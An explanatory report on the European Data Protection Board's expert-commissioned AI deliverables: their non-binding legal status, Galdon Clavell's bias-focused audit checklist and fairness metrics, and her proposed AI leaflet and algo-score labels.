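# The European Data Protection Board's expert projects on AI auditing and AI training

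## Who commissioned the documents and what legal weight they carry

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the European Union body that brings together the national data protection authorities. Since 2022 it has hired outside experts through its Support Pool of Experts (SPE) programme to write reports, build software and prepare training for those authorities. Several of these projects concern artificial intelligence. *AI Auditing* (Gemma Galdon Clavell, 2024) sets out a checklist for auditing AI systems and two proposals for informing the public about them. *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* (Marco Almada, 2025) is a training curriculum for people with a legal background, and *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data* (Enrico Glerean, 2025) is its technical counterpart. The programme calls the checklist, the two proposals and the two curricula deliverables,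 meaning work that an expert hands over under contract. None of the five is legally binding, though a law firm and a policy database, among others, have presented them as EDPB guidance.

### The two laws and the bodies behind them

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is one that handles the data on a controller's behalf. Article 5(2) requires a controller to follow the rules and be able to show that it does, a duty known as accountability.

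Every member state has at least one data protection authority, called a "supervisory authority" in the GDPR. Under Article 58, these authorities can demand information, carry out audits, order a controller to change or stop its data processing, and impose fines. The EDPB has no such powers over companies, and its *General Data Protection Notice* states that the EDPB "is not a supervisory authority". Under Article 68, it consists of the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Its job is to get the authorities to apply the GDPR in the same way.

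The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is newer than the GDPR, and Almada explains that EU lawmakers based it on product-safety law. It regulates AI systems themselves, whereas the GDPR covers the processing of personal data with any tool. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places detailed duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Almada warns that complying with one law may not be enough to comply with the other. The AI Act's duties for makers of AI systems mostly concern technical risks, but a controller under the GDPR must also take organisational measures, such as limiting how many people can operate a system.

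### How an SPE project comes about

The SPE began as a pilot, on terms that the EDPB's plenary (the meeting of all its members) adopted in December 2020. Project ideas usually come from a national authority with an enforcement problem, but the EDPB can also start a project itself. Contact points from the authorities meet regularly with the EDPB's secretariat, and part of their job is to spot work that needs an outside expert.

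According to the EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme*, the EDPB drafts terms of reference that describe the work, the requirements (such as expertise or languages) and the deliverables. The authorities that take part in the programme comment on the draft, and a panel that includes the EDPB's Chair and Deputy Chairs validates it. The EDPB then looks for an expert on its reserve list, which is made up of applicants who have passed an assessment but are not guaranteed work. It identifies those best qualified for the project and approaches the most qualified first. If that expert is unavailable or declines, the EDPB approaches the next.

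An authority often leads the project, alone or with others, but an EDPB subgroup, a taskforce or the secretariat may lead instead. The plenary decides separately whether to publish the results, and it does not always do so. When the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts* (2024) came out, the EDPB was withholding deliverables from two finished projects, one on an authority's audit laboratory and one on certification for data transfers. It was also keeping confidential a project in which an expert had helped one authority with an enforcement action.

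The EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025*, which the EDPB adopted on 15 April 2026, gives the latest figures. The secretariat had processed 897 applications since February 2022, and 635 experts were on the first reserve list, which expired on 10 February 2026. Of these experts, 71% had legal expertise, 25% had technical expertise and 4% had both. A second call for applicants opened in November 2025 and runs until August 2030. By the end of 2025 the EDPB had launched 30 projects, completed 25 and published the deliverables of 16. The programme's web page still gives older totals of 22 launched and 17 completed.

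The EDPB's list is short of technical experts. Only ten of the 66 experts who joined in 2025 had confirmed technical expertise, while the EDPB describes a growing trend of AI projects. It can hire only the best-qualified person who has applied and accepts the job.

### Who asked for what, and when

Spain's data protection authority proposed the auditing project. It wanted practical tools for checking GDPR safeguards in AI systems. According to the EDPB, the authority wanted to use them to inspect AI systems and to define methods that it could require third parties to follow.

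Greece's data protection authority requested the curricula. The EDPB said their main aim was to address a "critical shortage of skills on AI and data protection", which it saw as a key obstacle to privacy-friendly AI.

| Deliverable | Expert | Requesting authority | First completed | Updated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist for AI Auditing | Galdon Clavell | Spain | January 2023 | No update shown | 27 June 2024 |
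| Proposal for AI leaflets | Galdon Clavell | Spain | January 2023 | June 2024 | 27 June 2024 |
| Proposal for Algo-scores | Galdon Clavell | Spain | January 2023 | June 2024 | 27 June 2024 |
| Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection | Almada | Greece | December 2024 | No update shown | 5 June 2025 |
| Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data | Glerean | Greece | December 2024 | April 2025 | 5 June 2025 |

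The auditing project closed in February 2023, and the EDPB's document list dates its publication to 27 June 2024, sixteen months later. However, the EDPB had already listed the project as published in the report it adopted on 16 April 2024. Two of the three files contain updates from June, so the later date is correct for the versions now online.

The delay matters more than the confusion because the EU finished the AI Act in the meantime. The checklist, whose only date is January 2023, refers to a draft of the AI Act. Even Galdon Clavell's updated leaflet proposal still places the Act among proposals "being discussed right now".

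Other SPE reports also deal with AI. Isabel Barberà wrote on text recognition in 2023 and on large language models in 2025. Kris Shrishak delivered two reports in March 2024, on bias and on data subjects' rights, according to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2024* (2025).

### What the disclaimer covers

Every published deliverable carries a standard disclaimer in which the EDPB states that the views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect" its official position. The EDPB does not guarantee that the information is accurate, and says that neither it nor anyone acting on its behalf is responsible for how readers use it. It adds that it may redact passages to protect, for instance, someone's privacy or commercial interests.

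In its yearly reports on the programme, the EDPB drops the word "necessarily" and writes that the views do not reflect its official position. Including "necessarily" leaves open that the EDPB might agree with an expert on some point, but the deliverable is not evidence that it does under either wording. The web page for the EDPB's *AI Auditing* project has a blunter notice near the top: "This document was not produced by the EDPB." In the 2026 online edition of the legal curriculum, Almada adds that readers should not take study material for legal advice.

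### How official EDPB documents differ

"EDPB guidance" usually means guidelines, which the EDPB issues under Article 70(1)(e) of the GDPR, often after a public consultation. Because guidelines are not legislation, an authority can fine a controller for breaching the GDPR but not for departing from a guideline as such. Guidelines carry weight because the heads of the data protection authorities agreed on the text, and those same authorities handle complaints. A controller that reads the law differently therefore needs a good argument.

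The EDPB addresses Article 64 opinions to the authorities. A national authority must ask for one before it takes certain measures, such as approving binding corporate rules (a company group's internal rules for sending personal data abroad). Any authority, the Chair of the EDPB or the European Commission can also request an opinion on a question of general application. An authority that has submitted a draft decision must take "utmost account" of the opinion, and if it declines to follow it, the EDPB can issue a binding decision. Opinion 28/2024, on personal data in AI models, is an Article 64 opinion. The EDPB published it in December 2024, the same month Almada and Glerean finished their curricula.

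Binding decisions under Article 65 settle disputes between authorities. Typically, one authority leads a cross-border investigation, another objects to its draft decision, and the two cannot agree. The EDPB then decides, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the authorities concerned must comply. The company under investigation receives its final decision from a national authority, which must base it on the EDPB's ruling.

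An SPE deliverable goes through none of these procedures. The plenary votes on whether to publish it but takes no position on its content. The EDPB announced both kinds of document in a press release of 5 June 2025. It had "adopted" guidelines on data requests from authorities outside Europe, after public consultation, and had "presented" the two curricula, which it then "decided to publish" as PDF files. At a later plenary, according to a release reposted by the certification scheme Europrivacy, the EDPB adopted its own statement on smart glasses and published an SPE report on the same subject.

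The EDPB also classifies the auditing documents separately from its opinions. On its *Artificial intelligence* page, it labels Opinion 28/2024 "Opinion of the Board (Art. 64)" and provides it in 23 languages, while it labels the auditing documents "Support Pool of Experts projects" and provides them only in English. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers the SPE under "Supporting Enforcement", in a different chapter from guidance and opinions.

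### The authorities' hand in the drafting

A document may reflect more than the work of the expert named on its cover. The EDPB acknowledges that whoever leads a project "may provide significant input and feedback" on the deliverable, as Germany's federal authority did for Mathieu Cunche's audit criteria for business messaging services.

It is harder to tell how far this happened with the AI documents. Almada thanks four people for comments and guidance and two more for their support, but does not name their employers. CADE's *European Data Protection Board releases practical guide on AI and data protection* credits the Greek authority with contributions to the technical curriculum. In its account of the auditing project, the EDPB describes what Spain's authority wanted but does not say whether the authority's staff wrote any of it.

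An authority's involvement makes a deliverable a better guide to how that authority thinks. It adds no legal force, because officials who comment on a draft are not adopting a position for the EDPB. Expert work can still inform official documents. In 2025, for the first time, two teams drafting EDPB documents used SPE projects to answer technical questions. If the plenary adopts what such a team writes, readers should cite the adopted document.

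### Mislabelling, and what a citation can support

Outside summaries have often missed this. Digital Policy Alert's database of policy changes has an entry mistakenly titled *European Data Protection Board published guidelines on Law and Compliance in AI*, with the status "adopted". It also lists Glerean's curriculum as "adopted". In a third entry, Digital Policy Alert reports that the EDPB announced the "launch" of the auditing project on 27 June 2024, well over a year after Galdon Clavell had finished it. CADE also attributes a "practical guide" to the EDPB in its headline, although the text beneath names Glerean as the author.

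A more consequential case is *EDPB Checklist for AI Auditing and GDPR*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The firm mentions that the EDPB commissioned the work, but it calls the checklist "guidance", attributes Galdon Clavell's advice to the EDPB ("The EDPB advise"), and names her only in a footnote. It also tells clients that the questions indicate what data protection authorities will look for in a review.

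That inference has some support, because Spain's authority asked for an inspection tool and part of the checklist explicitly covers what an authority should record during an investigation. But Galdon Clavell herself cautions that a controller's own audit and an authority's inspection could differ. An inspector may be gathering evidence of an infringement, is confined to the GDPR and works under national rules on inspections. The checklist is therefore a reasonable hint about what interests Spain's authority, but only a weak hint about what any other authority will ask.

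A controller can cite the checklist as one expert's method that an authority requested and the EDPB published. It can also keep its completed answers as evidence for the accountability duty in Article 5(2), though an authority will judge them on their substance. It cannot claim that a system complies with the GDPR because it passes the audit, or that the EDPB has approved the method. Ignoring the checklist or having no AI leaflet does not in itself break the law. Galdon Clavell's interpretation of the GDPR articles she cites beside questions is not binding, although the articles themselves are. Spain's authority, or any other, could still ask for the same documents in an investigation, and the controller would have to answer because of the authority's powers under Article 58.

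## How the audit checklist works

The checklist that Spain's authority requested combines two tools. One is an audit method centred on bias, which Galdon Clavell (2023) calls an end-to-end, socio-technical audit (E2EST/AA) in *Checklist for AI Auditing*. The other is a list of about 150 questions for a data protection authority's inspector, under headings that each cite the GDPR. The questions appear in blocks between the audit steps, although the tools have different purposes. An auditor works with the developers to fix problems, while an inspector may be building a case against the developers' employer.

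An "end-to-end" audit follows a system from the choice of its training data to the point where a person handles its decision, according to a definition by Galdon Clavell reported in Computer Weekly. A "socio-technical" audit examines the system where it runs, with its real data and the people it affects. Most of the work concerns what happens before and after the model computes anything, because a model that scores well on its own tests can still do harm in use.

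### Model card and system map

The auditor starts with a model card, a short record of what a model is for, what data trained it and how it performs. The developers give the system's name and version history, its owner and suppliers, the people responsible for it and its risk level under the AI Act. They also describe its purpose, the organisation around it and the role of humans. The card also covers the sources and types of training data, the reasons for choosing the model, the variables it uses and its objective function (the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise). The remaining fields cover fairness metrics, protected categories, impact rates for each group, and how a person can get an explanation or a review.

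The auditor also records whether eight kinds of supporting document exist. These include data-sharing agreements, ethics approvals, public code repositories and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The organisation must justify any that are missing. The auditor then has an initial overview of the system and a list of points to investigate.

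The GDPR references on the card need checking against the law. Beside "protected categories", for example, Galdon Clavell cites Articles 13(1)(e) and 14(1)(e), which do not concern discrimination but require a controller to tell people who receives their data.

The auditor uses the card to draft a system map, which the developers complete and validate. The map separates the model, the system and the process. The model is the trained algorithm. The system is the whole technology around it, such as a transport app whose model predicts demand and adjusts prices. The process covers everything that happens to a single case, from its arrival to the final decision and what people do with that decision, so it can include a caseworker who routinely overrides the model.

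### The inspector's questions

The inspector's questions fall into five groups with 25 headings. Three groups come with the system map and the other two with the bias analysis.

| Group | Headings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and transparency | 3 | Inventory, responsibilities, transparency |
| Purpose | 6 | Intended uses, context, proportionality, recipients of data, storage, people affected |
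| Bases | 5 | Development policy, data protection officer, theoretical model, methodology, architecture |
| Data management | 4 | Quality, origin, preprocessing, bias control |
| Verification and validation | 7 | Validation process, tests, performance, consistency, robustness, traceability, security |

An auditor can answer some questions by glancing at the file, such as "Is a Data Protection Officer appointed? If not, why?" (The data protection officer, or DPO, advises an organisation on the GDPR and monitors its compliance.) Others are more substantive, such as whether the organisation has defined the situations in which nobody should use the AI component, or whether error thresholds differ between categories of people. An organisation can answer many of the questions by producing a document, so good answers may be more a sign of careful record-keeping than of a fair system.

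The checklist's questions follow *Requisitos para Auditorías de Tratamientos que incluyan IA* (2021), a set of audit requirements from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Both documents have the same five groups and 25 headings, in the same order. Most of the 2021 document's controls, which are statements for an auditor to verify, reappear in the checklist as questions in English. For example, "Potential users of the AI component are categorised" becomes a question about whether they are categorised. Galdon Clavell does not credit the earlier document.

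The checklist omits some useful advice from the AEPD's list. The AEPD intended auditors to choose the items that suit the case and its risks, and expected far more scrutiny of a system that can deny someone an essential service than of a spam filter. Galdon Clavell instead tells the inspector, under every heading, to check "at least" the questions that follow, which makes them a minimum. The 2021 control on historical bias also gives remedies, such as finding another data source or cleaning the data, but the checklist includes only the question of whether anyone has verified the absence of earlier bias.

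### Where bias enters

Bias in the technical sense is any deviation from a standard, and a model may need some. Galdon Clavell instead uses the word to mean unfairness and discrimination, and she distinguishes the moment when bias enters from its source, or cause. She names eight moments and writes each as an arrow. The right-hand column below describes them for a hiring system.

| Moment | What happens in hiring |
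|---|---|
| World → Data | An employer's past decisions become records |
| Data → Population | Developers decide which applicants the records stand for |
| Population → Sample | They pick the records that will train the model |
| Sample → Variables + Values | They choose what to measure and how to code it |
| Variables + Values → Patterns | The model learns what past recruits had in common |
| Patterns → Predictions | It scores new applicants |
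| Predictions → Decisions | A recruiter accepts or overrides the scores |
| Decisions → World | People get jobs or do not, and new records follow |

She also lists 17 sources of bias, from "selection bias" to "hot hand fallacy", but defines none of them, so an auditor must already know the terms or look them up. Historical bias belongs to the pre-processing stage. If an employer used to favour men, a model trained on accurate records of its decisions will learn to favour them too. Overfitting occurs during in-processing, when a model learns a coincidence in its training examples as a rule, such as several good employees having attended the same school. Automation bias arises in post-processing, when a recruiter accepts a ranking because a computer produced it.

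For each possible source of bias, the auditor chooses documents to examine and tests to run, and interviews the developers. Galdon Clavell accepts that an inspector may not have time for all of this. At a minimum, the inspector defines the protected groups, tests the system's outputs against a benchmark, examines the training data and calculates fairness metrics.

### What the fairness metrics measure

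Take an invented example, in which a hiring filter screens 200 men and 200 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 52 of 80 (65%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | 3 of 140 (2.1%) |

The risk difference is the gap between the selection rates, or 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, or 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6. Galdon Clavell gives the formulas as p1 − p2 and p1/p2 without saying which group comes first. If the men's rate were the numerator, the ratio would be 1.67.

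The filter favours men on all three measures. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, but the rates for men and women differ by 12 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among qualified applicants, but the filter selects 65% of qualified men and 55% of qualified women. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the filter selects 6.7% of unqualified men and 2.1% of unqualified women.

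The checklist sets no threshold for any of them. The inspector raises any inconsistency with the developers and must judge how large a gap is acceptable. That judgment can decide whether a model counts as biased. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders ran several bias tools on a model that predicts income from US census data (*How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, 2024). IBM's AI Fairness 360 rated a seven-point difference between ethnic groups as "no bias" but rated the ratio for the same groups, 1.56, as "bias".

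The checklist also has no rule for telling whether a gap is real or due to chance. In the hiring example, if the filter treated both sexes alike, the 12-point gap in selection rates would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But the 10-point gap among qualified applicants is based on only 140 people and would occur by chance about one time in four.

The metrics can also conflict. Suppose the filter selected all 80 qualified men, all 60 qualified women and nobody else. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it would select 40% of the men and 30% of the women, a risk difference of 0.10. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that when groups differ in how many members count as qualified, some metric will always show a disparity. One of the inspector's questions, whether human supervision ensures that results are "bias-free", therefore can't be answered with a simple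 yes.

A worse problem is that bad data can produce good scores. The same paper describes a fictional company so known for not hiring women that only very strong women apply. The company then accepts men and women at equal rates. Under a model trained on its records, women will need stronger qualifications than men to be accepted, but the acceptance rates will still match. The auditor can catch this by comparing the applicants with the wider population and looking for proxies, which are variables that indirectly reveal someone's sex. This is a good reason to examine the training data as well as calculate metrics.

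The census test compared training data from 1994 with a much later census and found too many white people in the training data. The paper treats the mismatch as irrelevant to its argument, but some of the gap may reflect changes in the US population.

An auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. The AEPD noted in 2021 that a controller can check for sex discrimination only if it has collected people's gender, even when the model never uses gender. Data on ethnicity or health are harder to use because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. In 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for strict limits on using sensitive data to detect bias in AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion On Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). The checklist includes a question about justifying the use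 of such data but does not explain how to obtain them lawfully.

### Adversarial audits and the three reports

Galdon Clavell adds an optional adversarial audit, in which the auditor studies a running system from outside, because some problems appear only after launch and developers may give an auditor incomplete information. She highly recommends it for high-risk systems and for those that learn patterns without labelled examples. The auditor gathers large amounts of data on outcomes by scraping websites, interviewing users, asking them to donate data or creating fake profiles to see how the system reacts ("sockpuppeting"). An auditor who collects personal data this way also takes on GDPR duties, which the checklist does not cover.

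This kind of audit can also be done on its own when a regulator or an affected community has no access to the system. Iliyana Nalbantova, a researcher at Galdon Clavell's company Eticas, told Computer Weekly that developers are often unwilling to carry out internal audits because nothing requires them to.

The auditor then writes up the work in up to three kinds of report:

- The internal report records the process, the problems and the fixes that developers have made or could make. Nobody has to publish it.
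- The public report describes the system, the audit method, the improvements and any further recommendations. It also proposes how often to repeat the audit and with which metrics.
- Periodic reports show whether the developers have kept testing for bias and controlling its effects. Each one refers back to the first audit, and the parties may agree on separate internal and public versions.

Galdon Clavell notes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial ones, propose solutions, monitor them and report on the results. This can make an audit more useful to developers, but it also means that auditors judge the results of their own recommendations. The checklist has no safeguard against this.

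### Passing without a pass mark

Galdon Clavell writes that for a system to "pass", someone must have addressed its impact, its proportionality, participation by those affected and their means of redress. She gives no scores and does not say how many failings are too many, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same system passes.

Other auditors have tried to avoid that. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), largely the work of the auditing firm BABL AI, proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing, in which the auditor checks a company against criteria set in advance. For hiring tools, the paper derives these criteria from New York City's law on bias audits. This makes verdicts easier to compare, but a tool can meet a narrow criterion and still be unfair. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that under New York's measure an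 employer looks fair if it hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female ones.

A larger limit, which Galdon Clavell concedes, is that an audit examines an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. This is truer of her bias method than of the inspector's questions. Under "proportionality and necessity", an inspector looks for evidence that the organisation compared the AI component with other options, and for its reasons for using AI at all. The inspector can then tell whether the organisation made a case for the system, but still has to decide whether the case is good enough.

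### Language models and agents

Galdon Clavell finished the checklist in January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. She meant it for systems that make decisions about people from known data sources, in areas such as hiring, health and fraud detection. She includes natural language processing, but nothing in the checklist deals specifically with large language models.

Much of the checklist still works when a language model does a familiar job. If a recruiter uses one to rank applicants, an auditor can compare selection rates as before or submit invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The questions about contracts, version control and human oversight also still apply. The question about how far results may vary for identical or similar inputs applies too, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

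The model card is harder to apply, because a company that rents a model from a large developer will seldom know what data trained it. The checklist suggests reverse engineering when the code is unavailable, but that will not recover a list of training documents. Open-ended text is even harder to audit, because equal opportunity and equalized odds require people to be sorted into "qualified" and "unqualified", and a chatbot's conversations do not do this. Barberà's 2025 report for the SPE covers the risks of language models separately. The EDPB says the report builds on earlier SPE work, particularly her project on text recognition, and on a taskforce report about ChatGPT, but does not list the checklist as a basis for it.

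The checklist is even harder to apply to agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software. It has questions about connections to other components and about who receives data, but it is designed around a fairly stable path from data to prediction to decision, and an agent may choose a new path for every task. The AEPD has since published guidance for agents that consult memory, call tools or contact third parties. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, the guidance warns that an agent can change who receives data and how long they keep it. The guidance also recommends controls on automation and oversight of agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (2026). An inspector examining an agent would need questions on these points as well as the checklist.

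### Eticas and its commercial interest

Galdon Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas, which sells algorithmic audits. The end-to-end method is the company's own. The Index Project's *Eticas Algorithmic Auditing Methodology* (2023), an award entry, presents it under that name and credits her with the design. The OECD's *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, a speaker profile, calls her audit framework the foundation of the firm's flagship product. The adversarial techniques of scraping, crowdsourcing and sock puppets also appear in Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023).

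Eticas also contributed to the inspector's questions. The AEPD based its 2021 requirements on a study it had commissioned from the company and supervised, and experts from several Spanish research and professional bodies reviewed the result. Two years later, the company's founder reworked those requirements for a project the AEPD had proposed. The outside reviews give the questions some independent support, but the agreement between the 2021 document and the checklist doesn't show that two separate teams reached the same view.

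The commercial stake has since grown. Mozilla describes Eticas.ai as venture-backed and says its ITACA software automates the analysis of predictive and language model tools. The company would benefit if regulators treated its audit method as the standard, but the checklist does not mention Eticas. This commercial interest does not make the method wrong, and the arguments against relying on a single metric do not depend on who makes them, but it is a reason to want tests by outsiders. The 2024 comparison, which credits the Eticas approach with four capabilities and each of three rivals with one, was written by the company's founder and two co-authors, one of them also at Eticas.

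### Evidence of use

There is no public evidence that an authority inspected a system with the checklist in 2025 or 2026, or that an independent auditor adopted it. Galdon Clavell's project aimed to develop and pilot tools, but the checklist describes no trial. Law firms, including Mason Hayes & Curran and Steptoe, did notice the checklist. Steptoe's *The European Data Protection Board published the results of the AI auditing project* describes it as an approach that authorities can use, but this is evidence only of publicity.

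Later work has often used other approaches. The EDPB lists audit checklists among the contents of Glerean's technical curriculum. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions follows ISO 31000:2018, a general risk management standard, according to the National Law Review's *EDPS Issues Comprehensive AI Risk Management Guidance for EU Institutions* (2025).

The most likely occasion for using the checklist was a "bootcamp" on AI and AI auditing that the EDPB's secretariat held in Brussels on 1 and 2 October 2025 for about 50 experts from 24 data protection authorities. In its published account, the EDPB says the aim was to exchange knowledge and best practices, but it does not say whether anyone used the checklist.

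## The proposed AI leaflet and algo-score

Galdon Clavell's checklist is for people who inspect AI systems, while the other two deliverables would inform people who buy the systems or are affected by their decisions. The AI leaflet is a public information sheet similar to the leaflet in a medicine pack. The algo-score is a letter grade based on the EU energy label.

### The lesson from medicine

*Proposal for AI leaflets* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) compares today's AI market with the early drug trade, when companies sold medicines on untested claims. It quotes a 1902 advertisement for heroin as a remedy for coughs, bronchitis and asthma. After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, a 1938 US law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The US regulator later refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its manufacturer had not shown basic facts about its effects.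 In Europe, where women took it in early pregnancy, many babies died and thousands more were born with severe health problems. Europe then adopted common drug rules, which now require a leaflet in every pack.

This history is a better argument for approval before sale than for leaflets. According to *The Food and Drug Administration*, a study by the US research group AI Now Institute, the 1938 law banned companies from marketing a drug until they had applied to the regulator with proof of safety. The regulator kept thalidomide off the US market by refusing to approve it, and no leaflet was involved. Under Galdon Clavell's proposal, developers would publish the leaflet when they release the system, with no approval step. The AI Now Institute (2024) cautions that US drug regulation offers lessons for AI but is not a road map.

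A closer precedent for the leaflet is *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), a guide written for Spain's Labour Ministry on what employers must tell workers about algorithms. It sets out employers' existing duties under the GDPR and under a Spanish rule that gives workers' representatives a right to the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind such systems. In one example, a delivery platform excludes riders more than a kilometre from the restaurant, ranks the rest half on distance and half on their availability at busy times, and must disclose those weights.

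The AI leaflet extends the idea to any system that affects people's rights or life chances, but no law requires one. It would also include less detail about variables, since developers would describe the kinds they use and identify the influential ones without having to give the weights.

### Inherited liability and long supply chains

Galdon Clavell also argues that the leaflet would help companies that buy AI models. These companies often retrain a model on their own data and use it to make decisions. If those decisions are discriminatory, the buyer can be legally responsible even though another company built the faulty part, which she calls "inherited liability". Buyers, especially small firms, have little information beyond marketing claims, and a standard leaflet would let them compare products before buying.

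The term is slightly misleading under the GDPR. An employer that uses a purchased system to screen applicants is itself a controller, so it has its own duties rather than just taking over the supplier's. A leaflet may help the employer choose a better product, but it would not shift responsibility back to the supplier. An employer that bought a system despite a leaflet showing poor results for women might even find its position harder to defend.

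Model cards, which Google researchers proposed, already provide some of this information. Galdon Clavell finds them too narrow because they focus on the model alone. A recruitment service might combine a language model from one company with ranking software from another, and an employer might then use it for jobs nobody had tested it on. Her leaflet would cover the whole system, including each supplier's part and the uses that its developers have ruled out. However, the template has no field for the components' leaflets, so a buyer at the end of a long supply chain would still have to track them down.

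She also wants the technical staff who make the design decisions to fill in the leaflet. In her experience, legal teams often write DPIAs without the access or skills to assess the technology.

### The six blocks

The table takes one field from each block of the template and shows what the developer of an invented hiring filter might write.

| Block | Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Suppliers' role | One company built the ranking model and another the CV reader |
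| Process | Human roles | A recruiter checks every rejection and overturned 4% last year |
| Training and validation data | Period and places covered | Applications to Spanish offices, 2018 to 2023 |
| Model | Objective function | The formula for the prediction error that training minimises |
| Bias and impacts | Impact rates by category | Selected 30% of men and 18% of women before a fix, 30% and 26% after it |
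| Redress | Redress metrics | 40 requests for review, 9 decisions changed |

The model card in Galdon Clavell's checklist has the same six blocks as the leaflet, in the same order and with mostly the same wording in the fields. It even has a field for "Leaflet version". Her criticism of model cards therefore hardly applies to her own version, though it does apply to Google's format.

The leaflet adds definitions of the fields and two pieces of information. One is the impact rates before and after each technical intervention, which would let a reader see whether a fix worked. In the example, the fix cut the gap between men and women from 12 percentage points to four. Developers would also have to justify any difference between a group's selection rate and its "demographic weight". Galdon Clavell does not say whether this weight is the group's share of applicants or of the population, and the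 choice matters if an employer's reputation discourages women from applying.

The other addition is an "audit score", which is listed as a field but not defined. It cannot come from the checklist, which produces no score. If Galdon Clavell means the algo-score, the two proposals are circular, because a system's algo-score depends partly on whether it has an AI leaflet.

### Who the leaflet is for

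Galdon Clavell wants the leaflet to provide "meaningful transparency". She uses the UK data protection regulator's test that information must be realistically accessible to a member of the public. But she writes that the leaflet is "intended for a tech-savvy audience". She also writes that organisations should use algo-scores to help end users understand and choose.

The template suits the technical audience better than the public. Few rejected job applicants could use an objective function or an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines two kinds of error). They could use the fields on human review and appeals, but would have to find them among the technical entries. A medicine leaflet is written for patients, so the comparison is weakest for the public. The AI leaflet makes more sense as a data sheet for buyers, regulators and campaign groups.

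Galdon Clavell recommends expert consultation and industry pilots before the template is final, arguing that standards become meaningful only when the law imposes them or when the people affected help to shape them. She acknowledges that a leaflet may soon be out of date, so she says developers should revise it after any major change to the system, and sooner if the system learns without labelled examples. She calls the leaflet "good enough" as one of several tools, alongside audits.

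### Why not a Nutri-Score for AI

Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Proposal for Algo-scores*, looks at two labels that European shoppers already know. One is Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E with a simple formula:

score = negative points − positive points

*Nutri-Score algorithm* contains a table by Julia, the chair of Nutri-Score's scientific committee, that gives the original points. A food receives up to 10 negative points each for energy, sugars, saturated fat and sodium. It receives up to five positive points each for fibre, protein, and a group that includes fruit, vegetables and nuts. Subtracting the positive points from the negative points gives a score between −15 and 40, where lower is better.

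Suppose two cereals each have 14 negative points. One has no positive points and scores 14. The other has fruit and fibre worth eight positive points, so it scores 14 − 8 = 6, a healthier score despite the same negative points. The French research centre CRESS describes a revised formula that is stricter on sugar and salt, but protein and fruit still earn positive points.

An AI score that worked this way would let a developer make up for discrimination with, say, excellent security. Galdon Clavell rejects the model because many stakeholders would probably find such trade-offs unacceptable.

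She also reviews four labels for digital technology:

- The AI ethics label, from a group at Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives separate grades from A to G for six values, such as privacy and justice. It relies on minimum requirements, so good practice in one place cannot offset bad practice in another. Galdon Clavell considers it the most developed of the four, but says it has not caught on and is somewhat removed from legal requirements.
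- The Dataset Nutrition Label describes a dataset, with badges and colour-coded alerts. She finds it useful for transparency but not for comparing products.
- The Open Ethics label is voluntary and rewards open data and open source code.
- France's Numérique Responsable label deals with sustainability and the environmental effects of digital services.

### The energy label without the watt

Galdon Clavell prefers the energy label as a model. People recognise it at once, it can show a main measure alongside other icons, and it gives manufacturers a reason to aim for a better grade. Regulators calculate the grade differently for fridges and tyres, so she thinks an algo-score could use somewhat different methods for social media platforms, language models and biometric systems.

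But an energy label reports a physical quantity. A lamp's class depends on how many watts it uses to produce a given amount of light, which a laboratory can measure. AI has no such unit, and fairness metrics can contradict one another. Galdon Clavell acknowledges this problem and proposes checking whether developers have completed certain tasks and can produce the documents. The checks cover three levels:

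- AI governance includes the appointment of a DPO, compliance with technical standards, and documents such as a DPIA and an AI leaflet.
- Model fairness and performance includes model cards, key metrics and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.
- Post-market monitoring and auditing includes regular bias audits, incident reports and ways for people to challenge decisions.

Completing more of the work would earn a better letter. A developer that went further could add one to three plus signs to any letter, for instance by having an independent auditor verify its information or by opening its data to researchers. (The incentive to hire auditors would also benefit firms like Galdon Clavell's own.)

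The plus signs are an odd choice, because the EU had already decided to remove them from most energy labels. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) explained that the top class could be anything from A to A+++ depending on the product, so customers might wrongly think that a better class existed. The consumer group BEUC (2017) pointed to research showing that shoppers were less motivated to choose the top class without a clear "buy A" message. Labels on the plain A to G scale reached shops in March 2021. An algo-score with plus signs on every letter could be even more confusing, since a buyer would not know whether B+++ was better than A.

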